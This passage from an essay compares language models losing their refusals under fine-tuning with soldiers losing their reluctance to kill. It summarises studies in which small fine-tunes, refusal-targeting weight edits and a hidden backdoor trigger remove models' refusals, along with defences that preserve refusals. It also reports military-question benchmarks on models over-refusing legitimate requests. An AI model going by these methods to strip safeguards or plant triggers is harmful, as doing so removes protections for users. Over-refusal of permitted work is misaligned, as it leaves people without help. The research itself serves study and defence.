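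That test is less specific than it looks, because the intervention raised the divergence from the base model to between 6 and 10 throughout the answer, several times the highest value that refusal training had produced. A change that large may stop harmful continuations without supplying whatever the training left out. A weak signal at late positions also can't be the whole explanation, because base models learn from the same kind of penalty and still predict text well thousands of tokens into a document. The missing examples that Qi and colleagues describe would explain why refusal training in particular has little effect at late positions.

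### How few examples it takes

Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can remove most of a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama assistant on 100 such examples and measured how often it gave harmful answers to test requests. The rate was 1.5 percent before fine-tuning, 22.4 percent after two weight updates, 76.4 percent after four, and 87.9 percent after six.

The penalty of −ln *p* helps explain the speed. If the assistant gives the opening of a compliant answer a probability of 0.01, the penalty there is 4.6. For a later word that it already gives a probability of 0.7, the penalty is only 0.36. Training therefore adjusts the assistant most at the opening, where most of the restraint is. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the penalty and the resulting adjustments were largest over the first few tokens.

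*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) reports that a newer Llama model's refusals deteriorated rapidly after fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. The same fine-tuning raised the share from 7.3 to 63.6 percent in Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba had also trained to refuse.

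Guo and colleagues also gave the Llama model extra refusal training before training it on the harmless examples. After 10,000 additional refusal examples, it gave no harmful answers, but training on 100 harmless examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 59.6 percent. With only 256 additional refusal examples, the rate reached 85.7 percent, higher than for the model with no extra refusal training.

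A careful customer probably could not prevent the damage by screening out a few odd examples. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 harmless examples that conflicted least with refusal, by two different measures, and the models fine-tuned on them still gave harmful answers to between 53 and 71 percent of the requests.

The harmless training also lowered Llama's score on a broad multiple-choice exam from 68.6 percent to 55.0. After 5,000 examples the score was 28.0, when guessing would give 25. So the training damaged the model in general, although it damaged refusals most. A gentler method called LoRA trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the exam score at 68.2 and harmful answers at 2.4 percent, lower than before. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama's rate of harmful answers rose to 44.8 percent, but Qwen's reached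 only 9.1.

Qi and colleagues had also found mixed results with harmless data. The Llama 2 assistant gave harmful answers to 23.4 percent of requests after they fine-tuned it to summarise conversations, but to only 3.3 percent after they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Gemma hardly changed after either kind of fine-tuning. Because harmless fine-tuning can remove anywhere from almost none to most of a model's refusals, a company that does it has to test the result.

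Guo and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single data-centre graphics processor, using models with seven or eight billion weights. Larger models need more hardware, but the resources involved are still small compared with those an army uses to train soldiers.

### From recognising harm to refusing

Guo and colleagues argue that a model that no longer refuses harmful requests still recognises them but answers anyway. In their view, a base model learns to represent harmful content during its original training, refusal training teaches it to refuse when it recognises that content, and fine-tuning then breaks the link between recognition and refusal.

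The evidence comes from measurements inside the model, which processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. At each layer, researchers can measure how strongly the model favours words that open a refusal over words that open an answer. In the fine-tuned Llama model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for answering grew earlier and ended up higher.

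Guo and colleagues also transplanted the state of one layer from the unaltered model into the fine-tuned one as it began its reply. A transplant at the final layer restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing, but it would have worked wherever the damage was, because the final state determines the next word almost by itself. Transplants at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative. If the damage had been early in the network, transplanting the unaltered state from just after it should have been enough.

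They also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. For a harmful request, let *g* list how fast the log-probability of a refusal changes with each weight. Averaging *gg*ᵀ over many requests gives a matrix F, the empirical Fisher information. If the weights move a small distance ε in the direction of a unit vector *u*, the mean squared change in log-probability is about ε²*u*ᵀF*u*. The largest possible value of *u*ᵀF*u* is the sharpness, and it occurs in the direction where refusals are most fragile.

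In one part of the last layer, training on 100 harmless examples multiplied the sharpness for refusals by 11.2, but the sharpness for science questions by only 1.2. The same small change to the weights, in the worst direction, would therefore change the log-probability of refusing about 3.3 times as much as before (the square root of 11.2). Guo and colleagues take this increase in sharpness as the cause of the fragility. But it could partly be a result of the model refusing less. The log-probability of a response tends to be most sensitive when the response is improbable, so sharpness should rise in any model that has just stopped refusing.

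Other evidence supports the idea that a model can recognize harmful requests without refusing them. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples each. The models then complied with at least 97 percent of the harmful requests in one test. Simple classifiers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the models' internal states, about as well as before. Because Tian and colleagues trained a new classifier for each model, this shows that the information was still there, but not that the original recognition mechanism survived.

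Asif and Amiri think fine-tuning does more than break the route to refusal. They looked at a small group of directions in a model's internal state that are linked to refusal. During fine-tuning on harmful examples, harmful requests activated these directions less and less, and the directions themselves shifted. Both accounts may be right, because Guo and colleagues used harmless examples, while Asif and Amiri used harmful ones, which train directly against refusing. Both could also be right if a model keeps the information that a request is harmful but loses the structure that turned it into a refusal.

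Qi and colleagues found that a base model that starts with an apology usually carries on refusing, but harmful fine-tuning can evidently change what comes after the opening words as well as the opening itself. After such fine-tuning, one of Tian and colleagues' models still gave a refusing opening a probability of 0.9 or more on 32 of 110 test requests. On 22 of those 32, it began to refuse and then produced harmful content.

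### The danger grows with the size of the model

A model that complies with a harmful request does much less damage if its answer is wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore measured both whether a model complies with dangerous requests and how much it knows about the subject. They studied five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion weights.

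Most of these models complied with fewer than 5 percent of requests about biological weapons before their refusals were removed, and with up to 95 percent afterward. Removing the refusals hardly changed the models' scores on multiple-choice questions about related biology, which were about 55 percent for the smallest model and about 85 percent for the largest.

Dombrowski and colleagues estimate how dangerous a model is in practice by multiplying its compliance by its accuracy. They call the difference between the altered and the original model's scores the safety gap. Suppose compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent in both the smallest and the largest model, while accuracy stays at 55 percent in the smallest and 85 percent in the largest. The gap would be about 0.50 (0.90 × 0.55) for the smallest model and 0.77 (0.90 × 0.85) for the largest. The measured gap widened with model size in both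 Llama and Qwen 2.5.

The product may understate the growth. Each question had four options, so a model that knew nothing would score 25 percent by guessing. After correcting for guessing, the smallest model's score falls from 55 percent to 40 and the largest model's from 85 to 80, so the largest model knew about twice as much as the smallest. Fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the larger models lost less.

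Choosing the right option in a test is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, however, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a proxy. They also studied only two families of models. But the trend arises mainly because refusals hide what a model knows and larger models know more, which is probably true of other families too. A developer who tests a model only with its refusals in place will therefore underestimate what someone could do with the published weights, and the error will be largest for the most capable models.

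### Soldiers' questions

Armies have their own reasons to want models that refuse less. EdgeRunner AI, which builds language models for military use, measured models' refusals in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). Its staff argue that a model must answer a soldier's legitimate questions because military work is inherently violent and soldiers must understand terrorist tactics to defend against them.

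US Army veterans, mainly a man with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They aimed for questions that soldiers would really ask, and often, but that a model was likely to refuse. FitzGerald and colleagues gave the questions to 31 public models and three military ones.

Refusal rates among the public models ranged from 25.8 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 refused 95.2 percent of the questions and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6 percent. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't reflect a soldier's normal use. They also apply only to the versions tested, because developers often change how a model refuses between releases.

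Millière claims that models don't weigh their norms against each other, and a comparison of two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 bears on this. The version that writes out its reasoning before it answers refused 83.3 percent of the questions, while the version that doesn't refused 41.6 percent. So extra reasoning can go with more refusals, but if the questions were as legitimate as the veterans thought, more refusals are hardly a sign of better judgement.

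EdgeRunner had fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights, on military material. FitzGerald and colleagues then changed the fine-tuned model's weights to target the internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of the 221 questions in each category.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
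| After military fine-tuning | 3.0 | 0.3 | 96.7 |
| After the targeted change as well | 69.5 | 1.5 | 29.0 |

The military fine-tuning made almost no difference, since a change of 0.3 points is less than one question out of 221. The targeted change raised the number of questions the model answered from about 7 to about 154, but it still refused more than a quarter of them.

Removing more of the refusals made the model worse at other military tasks. The change that got it to answer 69.5 percent of questions lowered its scores on those tasks by an average of 2 percent. A stronger version raised the answer rate to 93.1 percent but lowered the scores by 14.3 percent. Beyond that, the model answered fewer questions again and its scores kept falling. FitzGerald and colleagues examined tasks that the altered model failed and the original got right, and found no pattern except that the altered model's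 reasoning was wrong more often. They conclude that a good military model would have to come from assistant training that never included this sort of refusal.

EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since it builds specialised military models. But it also reported that its own fine-tuned model refused almost everything, which reflects poorly on the company.

### General and targeted retraining

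The LoRA results show that the military fine-tuning doesn't contradict the experiment in which 100 harmless examples removed most of Llama's refusals. Training on new material can leave refusals intact if it changes the weights gently enough, but can otherwise destroy them. How the training changes the weights seems to matter more than whether its subject is violent. The two experiments also used different models, training methods and test questions, so no single cause of their different results stands out.

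The model fine-tuned on military material still refused soldiers' questions as often as before, until someone changed its weights to make it refuse less. So training in a subject can be separate from willingness to act on it. This has some bearing on Grossman's assumption that the rifle range made recruits willing to kill as well as better shots, though it isn't evidence of what happened to the recruits.

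EdgeRunner's other fine-tuned model, which was based on a model by the French company Mistral, refused only 33.8 percent of the questions. But the study gives no figure for the Mistral model before the military training, and that model may never have refused much more.

### Why the answer rate is a better measurement than Marshall's ratio

FitzGerald and colleagues gave every model the same 221 questions and could repeat them after each change to the weights, whereas Marshall had no fixed test. Differences between rows of the table therefore come from the models, apart from some chance variation. If we treat the questions as a random sample of similar questions, the 69.5 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, far too small to explain the rise from 3.0 percent.

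The study also separates the reasons for not answering, whereas Marshall's ratio combined every reason for not firing. FitzGerald and colleagues distinguish refusals from deflections, in which the model changes the subject or stays vague, and from replies in which the model lacks the information to answer. They count blank replies separately because those probably come from a filter outside the model. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave blank replies to 12.8 percent of the questions, and counting these as refusals would have made the model seem more reluctant than it was.

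The answer rate still has weaknesses. A program searched each reply for stock phrases such as "I can't", and a second model judged only the replies that contained one. All other replies counted as answers, even if they were vague or mistaken. When FitzGerald and colleagues tried three different judging models, any two agreed at least 98.6 percent of the time, but all three could have made the same mistakes. The researchers checked their method by hand as they developed it, and say they still want to test the judges against human labels.

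Outsiders can't fully check the result either, because the veterans' questions remain private. FitzGerald and colleagues offer a set of 1,047 model-written questions, and refusal rates on it roughly track those on the veterans' list. Outsiders can check more here than in Marshall's case, where the notebooks are missing, but they would need the original questions to verify the 69.5 percent.

No list of test questions can rule out a hidden trigger that switches off a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 assistant to respond to such a trigger when it appeared in a request. The model gave harmful answers to 7.6 percent of requests without the trigger and 90.9 percent of requests with it, so a tester who didn't know about the trigger would have found the model fairly safe.

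### Keeping refusals through fine-tuning

If refusals depend so heavily on the opening of an answer, protecting the opening should help preserve them. Qi and colleagues tried this by changing the fine-tuning penalty. Their version multiplies the push on each token by a weight

*w* = 2σ(β ln[*p*₀/*p*])

where *p*₀ is the probability that the original assistant gives the token, *p* is the probability that the model gives it now, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start *p* equals *p*₀, so *w* is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As *p* rises above *p*₀, the weight shrinks, and it shrinks faster if β is large.

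They set β to 0.5 for the first token of an answer, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Suppose that fine-tuning has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10. With β at 2, *w* is about 0.02, so fine-tuning barely raises the probability any further. With β at 0.1, *w* is about 0.89, so the model can keep learning the later parts of the answer.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples with this penalty, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 4.6 percent of requests, compared with 88.9 percent under the ordinary penalty. Gemma's rate fell from 81.6 percent to 1.9 percent. The models still learned most of what they otherwise would from harmless training, but sometimes learned less. Llama, for example, scored 37.4 percent instead of 41.7 percent on a set of mathematics problems.

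Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect of refusal training further into the answer. They trained the Llama assistant on artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. When given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it harmfully 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57 percent. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened its refusals less than before, but harmful fine-tuning could still override them.

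Tian and colleagues combine both ideas in a defence called SafeHold. It keeps the first token's probabilities close to the original model's, and throughout fine-tuning it also trains the model on complete refusals to eight fixed requests chosen by the provider. By their own figures, this cut harmful answers by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. In all 15 combinations of model and test, protecting both the opening and the rest of the refusal worked better than protecting either alone. The defended models wrongly refused only 2.7 percent of harmless requests.

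RefusalGuard, Asif and Amiri's method, works on the model's internal state instead of its words. It divides any change that fine-tuning makes to that state into a part along the directions linked to refusal and a part at right angles to them, and penalises only the first part, by the square of its length. If a change has length 5, with 3 along the refusal directions and 4 at right angles to them, the penalty is 9. Asif and Amiri report that models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families fine-tuned this way gave about as few harmful answers as the originals.

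A developer can also repair a model after fine-tuning has weakened its refusals. Bach and colleagues reduced a Llama 3.1 model's rate of harmful answers from 25.5 percent after harmless fine-tuning to 1.0 percent. They then ran a harder test on repaired models, starting each reply with a harmful opening. With their method, 44.5 percent of answers were harmful, close to the 47.4 percent for a model that had not been fine-tuned. With three rival methods, the rate was between 69 and 73 percent, although two of them had done fairly well on plain requests. A model can regain its ordinary refusal rate and still be easier to push into harmful answers than it was before fine-tuning.

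All these methods require the defender to control the training. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can use a different penalty when training its customers' models, or repair each model before handing it over. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs their own training and can leave the protection out. Some researchers have tried to build models that resist fine-tuning no matter who does it, but Dombrowski and colleagues note that later tests found these protections relatively brittle.

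## Whether the reluctance persists in people who have overridden it

A soldier who has killed may be as reluctant to kill as before, and nobody can tell by watching him fire. Psychologists have the same difficulty when an animal stops doing something it had learned to do, and over about a century of experiments they have developed several ways to check whether the learning is still there.

### How a learned response survives extinction

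Ivan Pavlov taught dogs to salivate at the sound of a metronome by giving them powdered meat after it. When he then ran the metronome without the meat, they gradually stopped salivating. Psychologists call this fading of a learned response extinction. But after a break of minutes or hours, the metronome made the dogs salivate again, even though no meat had followed it in the meantime. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) recounts that Pavlov took this return, now called spontaneous recovery, as proof that the dogs hadn't lost the memory. Spontaneous recovery is stronger after longer breaks. It weakens with each further round of extinction, but researchers have seen it in rats even after more than a hundred rounds.

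The obvious explanation of extinction is that the animal unlearns what it learned. A well-known model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 implies exactly that. Let V be the strength of the link between the metronome and the meat. Each trial changes it by

ΔV = *a*(λ − V)

where *a* is the speed of learning, and λ is 1 if the meat comes and 0 if it doesn't. With *a* at 0.2, a fully trained dog (V = 1) falls to 0.8 after one trial without meat, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten. The model then treats the dog like one that has barely begun its lessons. A rest should change nothing, and retraining should take about as long as the original training did. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes it as widely accepted that this part of the model is wrong.

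In 1975, Rescorla and Donald Heth showed that an extinguished response can return if the animal meets the outcome again without the signal, an effect called reinstatement. For example, a rat that has stopped fearing a tone may freeze at it again after a few shocks given without the tone. Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues add in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction* that shocks in an unrelated chamber don't bring the fear back.

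Mark Bouton's work is mostly about renewal, the return of a lost response when the setting changes. Suppose a rat learns in chamber A that a tone means a shock, and then hears the tone alone in chamber B until it no longer freezes. If it then hears the tone in A, it freezes again. It also freezes in a third chamber, where it has never been shocked or heard the tone alone, so leaving B is enough to bring the fear back. The setting can also be a drug state. Rats that lost their fear while on tranquillisers were afraid again once the drug wore off.

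Finally, an animal usually relearns an extinguished response much faster than it first learned it. In all four effects, the animal recovers something that the new experience alone couldn't have taught it, so it must have kept some of the original learning. Bouton, Maren and McNally (2020) conclude in *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of pavlovian and instrumental extinction learning* that extinction doesn't depend substantially on erasure. The animal mostly learns a second lesson, that the tone is safe here, which inhibits the first.

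The fear that returns in a new chamber is weaker than in rats that never went through extinction. The rats may carry over a little of the safety lesson from chamber B, or they may have lost a little of the original fear lesson. Neuroscientists also disagree about what extinction does in the brain. According to *Memory engram stability and flexibility*, some studies found that it reverses the changes between nerve cells that the fear training had made, while others found that a second memory suppresses the first. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* describes mice in which fear training and extinction involved separate groups of cells. When researchers switched on the fear cells with light, the mice froze even without the signal.

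A different procedure may erase a memory. In a preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that either of two tones might be followed by sugar water. Some mice then heard the first tone without sugar until they stopped licking in expectation of it, and these mice relearned the association within a few trials. Others went through the same extinction but also got sugar after the second tone. They relearned the first tone's association about as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40 percent never relearned it.

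Jeong and colleagues explain this by supposing that a mouse stores the share of sugar rewards that the tone preceded, and updates it only when sugar arrives. If the first tone preceded all of 20 rewards, the share is 100 percent, and no number of tones without sugar will change it. After another 60 rewards without that tone, it is 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. So whether the old lesson survives may depend on what an animal experiences besides the missing outcome. Just before retraining, the two groups responded about equally little to the first tone, so their behaviour at that point did not show which group still had the memory.

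### From a rat's fear to a soldier's reluctance

If Marshall was right about upbringing, a reluctance to kill is partly a learned response. A child hits someone, adults scold him, and he comes to dread hitting people. Later, as a soldier, he practises violence and nobody scolds him, which is something like extinction. Going home would then resemble leaving chamber B. His reluctance should return there, or after enough years, without anyone teaching it again.

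The comparison with extinction is loose, because training does more than withhold a scolding. It also rewards the recruit for a new act, and what the recruit learns that way could survive disuse too. The findings on extinction therefore aren't enough by themselves to suggest that the older lesson would prevail. But Anselme and Güntürkün report that the original memory is largely independent of its setting, whereas the memory of extinction depends on the setting where the animal acquired it. If soldiers are similar, the reluctance should carry over between war and home more easily than the lesson that killing has no bad consequences.

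If Grossman was right that the reluctance is inborn, soldiers never learned it, and these experiments apply to it only by analogy. Unlearned reactions, such as the jump at a loud noise, also weaken with repetition and recover after a rest, so an inborn aversion could plausibly come back too. Nobody can run the experiment needed to show this in people who have killed.

### Symptoms in soldiers who have killed

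The best available evidence comes from studies of veterans' health. *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010) used the screening records of 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty percent said they had killed someone in combat or had reason to believe their actions had led to others' deaths.

Soldiers who had killed had probably also been in more fighting, which can itself harm people. To separate the effect of killing from that of fighting, Maguen and colleagues adjusted for combat exposure. They measured it by asking soldiers whether they had been injured, whether they had seen dead bodies and whether they had watched anyone being killed. They also adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics. The table gives standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations symptoms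 rise when a factor increases by one standard deviation.

| Symptoms | Combat exposure | Killing |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Depression | 0.14 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Anger | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Soldiers who had killed also had 47 percent higher odds of reporting trouble in a marriage or relationship, and combat exposure made no significant difference here.

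Killing has a real but small effect on post-traumatic stress. Since 40 percent of the soldiers had killed, the standard deviation of the killing variable is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. With a standardized coefficient of 0.07, soldiers who had killed scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher than comparable soldiers who hadn't. Without adjusting for combat exposure and the other factors, the difference is about 0.43, so roughly two thirds of it is associated with those factors.

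Even the 0.14 may be too high or too low. Three yes-or-no questions can't capture how much fighting a soldier saw, so part of the remaining difference may be due to combat. But someone who shot a man and saw him die would presumably answer yes to the question about watching a killing, and adjusting for that answer removes some of the effect Maguen was looking for. She said in *Killing in Iraq combat linked with PTSD, alcohol abuse, other problems* (2010), a press release from the University of California, San Francisco, that taking a life can harm mental health "apart from every other experience of war", but the study adjusted for only three such experiences.

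Killing played a much larger role in Maguen's earlier study of Vietnam veterans. The study used clinical interviews with 259 men from a national survey in the 1980s, at least ten years after they came home. After adjustment for general combat experience, killing was associated with post-traumatic symptoms, dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings) and difficulty functioning. Maguen told UCSF (2009) that she was surprised how far the effects of combat "faded in comparison". In the later Iraq study, the coefficient of combat exposure for post-traumatic stress was nearly four times that of killing. The Vietnam veterans had many more years to think about what they had done, but the two studies also measured combat differently, so the contrast doesn't show that the effect grows with time.

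A further analysis of the Vietnam survey, described by UCSF (2012), found that the link between killing and suicidal thoughts held after adjustment for combat exposure, depression, substance use and post-traumatic stress disorder. If that is right, some of what follows a killing isn't an ordinary trauma reaction. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of deployment and combat*, Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 and called the overall results on suicide inconsistent. But they reviewed deployment and combat exposure, and combat exposure includes much besides killing.

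### Moral injury

Clinicians use "moral injury" for the lasting distress, especially guilt and shame, that can follow when someone does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates their deeply held moral beliefs. It can occur without any danger to the person, whereas post-traumatic stress disorder was long understood mainly as a reaction to danger. Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg, in *Occupational moral injury and mental health*, apply the idea of moral injury to work in general.

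Guilt over a lawful killing is more informative than guilt over an atrocity, which shows only that a man knows he did something terrible. If a soldier feels guilty about a killing that his superiors ordered and the law allowed, and for which he may even have received a medal, some standard against killing has survived that approval. *Moral injury themes in combat veterans narrative* (2022) reports that even sanctioned killings in war lead to symptoms beyond those of post-traumatic stress disorder, and may change a person's spiritual and ethical attitudes. UCSF's *Killing in War Leaves Veterans with Lasting Psychological Scars, Study Finds* (2016) describes interviews with veterans who had killed, in which researchers found guilt, shame and isolation that Maguen says can last for decades.

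The large studies can't separate lawful killing from other killing. The Iraq questionnaire had no question about who had died, and the Vietnam study counted killings of civilians and prisoners as well as enemy combatants. The Iraq study also didn't measure guilt. Its four questions about post-traumatic stress covered reliving an event, avoiding reminders, feeling numb and being constantly on guard. *Moral Injury and Mental Health*, a meta-analysis of 50 samples, found mostly moderate to large associations between moral injury and poor mental health. But depressed people tend to feel guilty about many things, so depression may account for part of that association.

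### Kilner on reflex and reflection

Peter Kilner, a US Army officer, gave an explanation of this guilt in *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2002). He argued that:

- Most soldiers arrive believing that it is wrong to kill another person.
- Range practice, battle drills and fire commands teach them to shoot before they can deliberate, so the belief never gets a chance to stop them.
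- Afterwards they do deliberate, and those who can't justify the killing to themselves suffer for it.

Kilner wanted the army to keep the drills and also explain why killing enemy soldiers is morally right. He based his explanation on self-defence.

Kilner's best example is Jason Moore, a young Ranger who fought in Mogadishu in 1993. Moore said that the Somalis running across an intersection two blocks away were "just targets out there", and that shooting them was like basic training. In another passage that Kilner quotes from the same interview, Moore described how he felt years later. He had come to think that the men he shot had mothers and children, and that at home he would have gone to jail for what had earned him medals. What upset him most was "how easy it was to pull the trigger".

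So he felt guilty partly because he had felt no reluctance when he needed it. This fits Kilner's account well, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that guilt is the old inhibition returning, because he reported having hardly any inhibition to override at two blocks' distance.

Kilner also describes a less clear case, in which a first sergeant in the Gulf War heard movement in a bunker, called on the people inside to come out, and fired three pistol shots into it when they didn't. He killed two Iraqis and seemed untroubled, but after further service in Somalia he attempted suicide twice. An officer in his unit thought he had acted against his nature. The sergeant may also have come to think that he should have checked who was inside. Kilner's justification for killing requires an imminent threat and no other way to avoid it. It isn't obvious that firing into the bunker without seeing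 who was inside met those conditions, so explaining the justification to him beforehand might have made him feel worse.

Kilner relies on testimony and doesn't compare soldiers who received a justification with soldiers who didn't. He reports that a Mogadishu veteran came to terms with his actions through his priest, his faith and his family, while men without these were "pretty torn up". Faith may have supplied a justification, but a priest and a supportive family also help people in other ways.

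### Does guilt show that the inhibition persists?

An inhibition that makes it hard to pull the trigger is different from a moral belief that one shouldn't, and the belief can remain after the inhibition is gone. Someone who has lied so often that it comes easily may still think lying is wrong, and lose sleep over one of his lies.

Guilt doesn't require an inhibition. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way that a bystander won't, yet he never overcame any reluctance, since he didn't choose to hit anyone. A soldier's distress over a man he killed could likewise come from having caused the death, whether or not he was ever reluctant to kill.

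If guilt comes from later judgement, it should depend on what a person believes about the killing. *The good kill* (2021), a book on just war, argues that soldiers suffer moral injury partly because they believe killing is always wrong, even when it is necessary. The setting also seems to matter. *Killing in Combat as a Potentially Morally Injurious Event* (2025) compared Norwegian veterans of peacekeeping missions with 4,053 who had served in Afghanistan, and reported that the psychological impact of killing differed between the two groups. There would be no reason to expect this difference if the inhibition reacted only to the act. It would make sense if killing fitted one mission better than the other, but other differences between the groups might also explain it.

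Other people's reactions can also supply the judgement. Maguen and colleagues warn that acquaintances and relatives may criticise veterans or ask them insensitive questions about killing, which makes veterans wary of talking about it. If a man was at ease with what he did until his sister stopped speaking to him, he may have learned something about himself, but his shame isn't evidence that an inhibition from boyhood survived the war.

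General trauma is a weaker alternative explanation, at least for guilt. In the Iraq study, post-traumatic stress was more closely linked to combat exposure than to killing, but killing was still linked to suicidal thoughts after adjustment for combat exposure and post-traumatic stress, which general trauma doesn't explain. *Treating Moral Injury* (Angelo, 2026) reports a trial in which veterans had better outcomes after a treatment aimed at the impact of killing than after present-centred therapy, which concentrates on current problems. This suggests that having killed is part of what troubles them, but doesn't show whether the trouble is an inhibition or a judgement.

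Many people who kill also report little distress. In the Iraq study, 22 percent of all the soldiers screened positive for post-traumatic stress. Even if every soldier who screened positive had killed, at least 45 percent of those who killed would have screened negative. By the stricter cut-off, which 13 percent met, the figure is at least two thirds. A lack of guilt would not show that these soldiers had lost their reluctance to kill. They may have been sure that they had done right, and someone can be sure of that and still hate the thought of doing it again.

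### Pleasure in killing

The evidence hardest to reconcile with a persisting reluctance comes from the historian Joanna Bourke. *An Intimate History of Killing* (1999) uses letters, diaries and memoirs to study how twentieth-century soldiers experienced killing, and some of them described excitement and even joy. According to Quick, the Canadian company commander, Bourke shows that killing in war is intimate and full of emotion and desire. Bourke also held that combat rearranges social ties without dissolving them, so a man can kill and remain attached to the people around him.

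Some of this may be bravado. Stouffer's team, whom Kilner quotes, thought that most American men had to overcome "an initial moral repugnance" to kill, and that men in combat were careful to hide it. But while soldiers may boast to comrades, veterans may also stress their guilt to a doctor or a civilian who expects to hear it. If we distrust Bourke's witnesses because they may have adapted their accounts to their audience, we have to be equally careful with Kilner's.

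Some combatants probably do take pleasure in violence. *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, a study of former combatants in Burundi, linked their violence more to enjoyment of aggression than to post-traumatic symptoms. These men had fought in a civil war where combatants also tortured and raped, so the finding may not apply well to a rifleman in a disciplined army. Still, it makes it hard to claim that everyone who kills is suppressing a horror of killing.

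Pleasure doesn't prove that the reluctance has gone, however. People who are afraid of heights sometimes enjoy a roller coaster, and their fear is part of the thrill. Excitement can also give way to other feelings. Quick writes of the "professional exhilaration" of commanding troops in combat and of the personal difficulties that followed. He had made friends among local elders in Afghanistan, and his company later killed members of their families without knowing it. We can explain his distress without assuming that an inhibition had survived, but it shows that a man can find combat exhilarating and still care deeply about whom he has killed.

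### Masked, removed or gated

Losing the reluctance altogether is the least likely outcome for most soldiers. Learned responses generally survive extinction, and many veterans still judge killing by the standards they grew up with. But those judgments reflect their beliefs more than their inhibitions, and the work on mice suggests that some kinds of experience may erase learned responses that ordinary extinction leaves intact. For men who came to enjoy cruelty over years of civil war, it is a serious possibility that the reluctance was removed, and another that they never had much of it.

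If the reluctance is only masked, a soldier should feel conflict when he fires. The hidden repugnance Stouffer describes fits that, and so does the rifleman he quotes, who said a man "sure feels funny inside the first time". Moore reported no conflict, which fits gating better. His reluctance may have been off because of his training, because everyone around him was shooting, or because the men he shot at were too far away for him to see their wounds. If distance was the reason, he already had the gate before he joined the army.

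On balance, the evidence suggests that the reluctance is probably gated in soldiers who fire easily in battle but recoil from killing elsewhere, and masked in those who fire in spite of themselves. That evidence is mostly what people said afterwards, so a better test would measure the reluctance itself. Researchers could ask veterans who had killed, and comparable veterans who hadn't, to perform the harmless pretend violence that made volunteers' blood vessels narrow, once in a military setting and once in an ordinary room. A reaction that appeared only in the ordinary room would suggest gating. If the veterans who had killed showed no reaction in either place while the others did, that would be the first direct sign that killing had removed at least part of the reluctance.

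## Whether the restraint persists in models that no longer refuse

Nobody can interview a model years later about its guilt, but researchers can read its internal states, retrain it and compare it with untouched copies. This allows at least three tests of whether its restraint persists:

- Reading internal states: researchers check whether something inside the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. If so, the information survives, but the model may not be using it.
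- Restoring refusal: researchers measure how little it takes to make the model refuse again. If it needs much less than a similar model that never learned to refuse, some of the original training probably survives.
- Trying other settings: researchers test the model in situations that the fine-tuning didn't cover. If it still refuses there, its restraint is gated. If it complies everywhere, its restraint could be masked or removed.

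### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model could stop refusing because it no longer detects that a request is harmful, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to distinguish the two cases in three models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion weights, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

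At each layer, they averaged the model's internal states over harmful requests that it refused, and again over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored new requests by

*s* = cos(*h*, *m*₁) − cos(*h*, *m*₀)

where *h* is the internal state for the new request, *m*₁ is the harmful average and *m*₀ is the harmless average. The cosine is 1 if two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. A request with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3, so it is more like the harmful requests.

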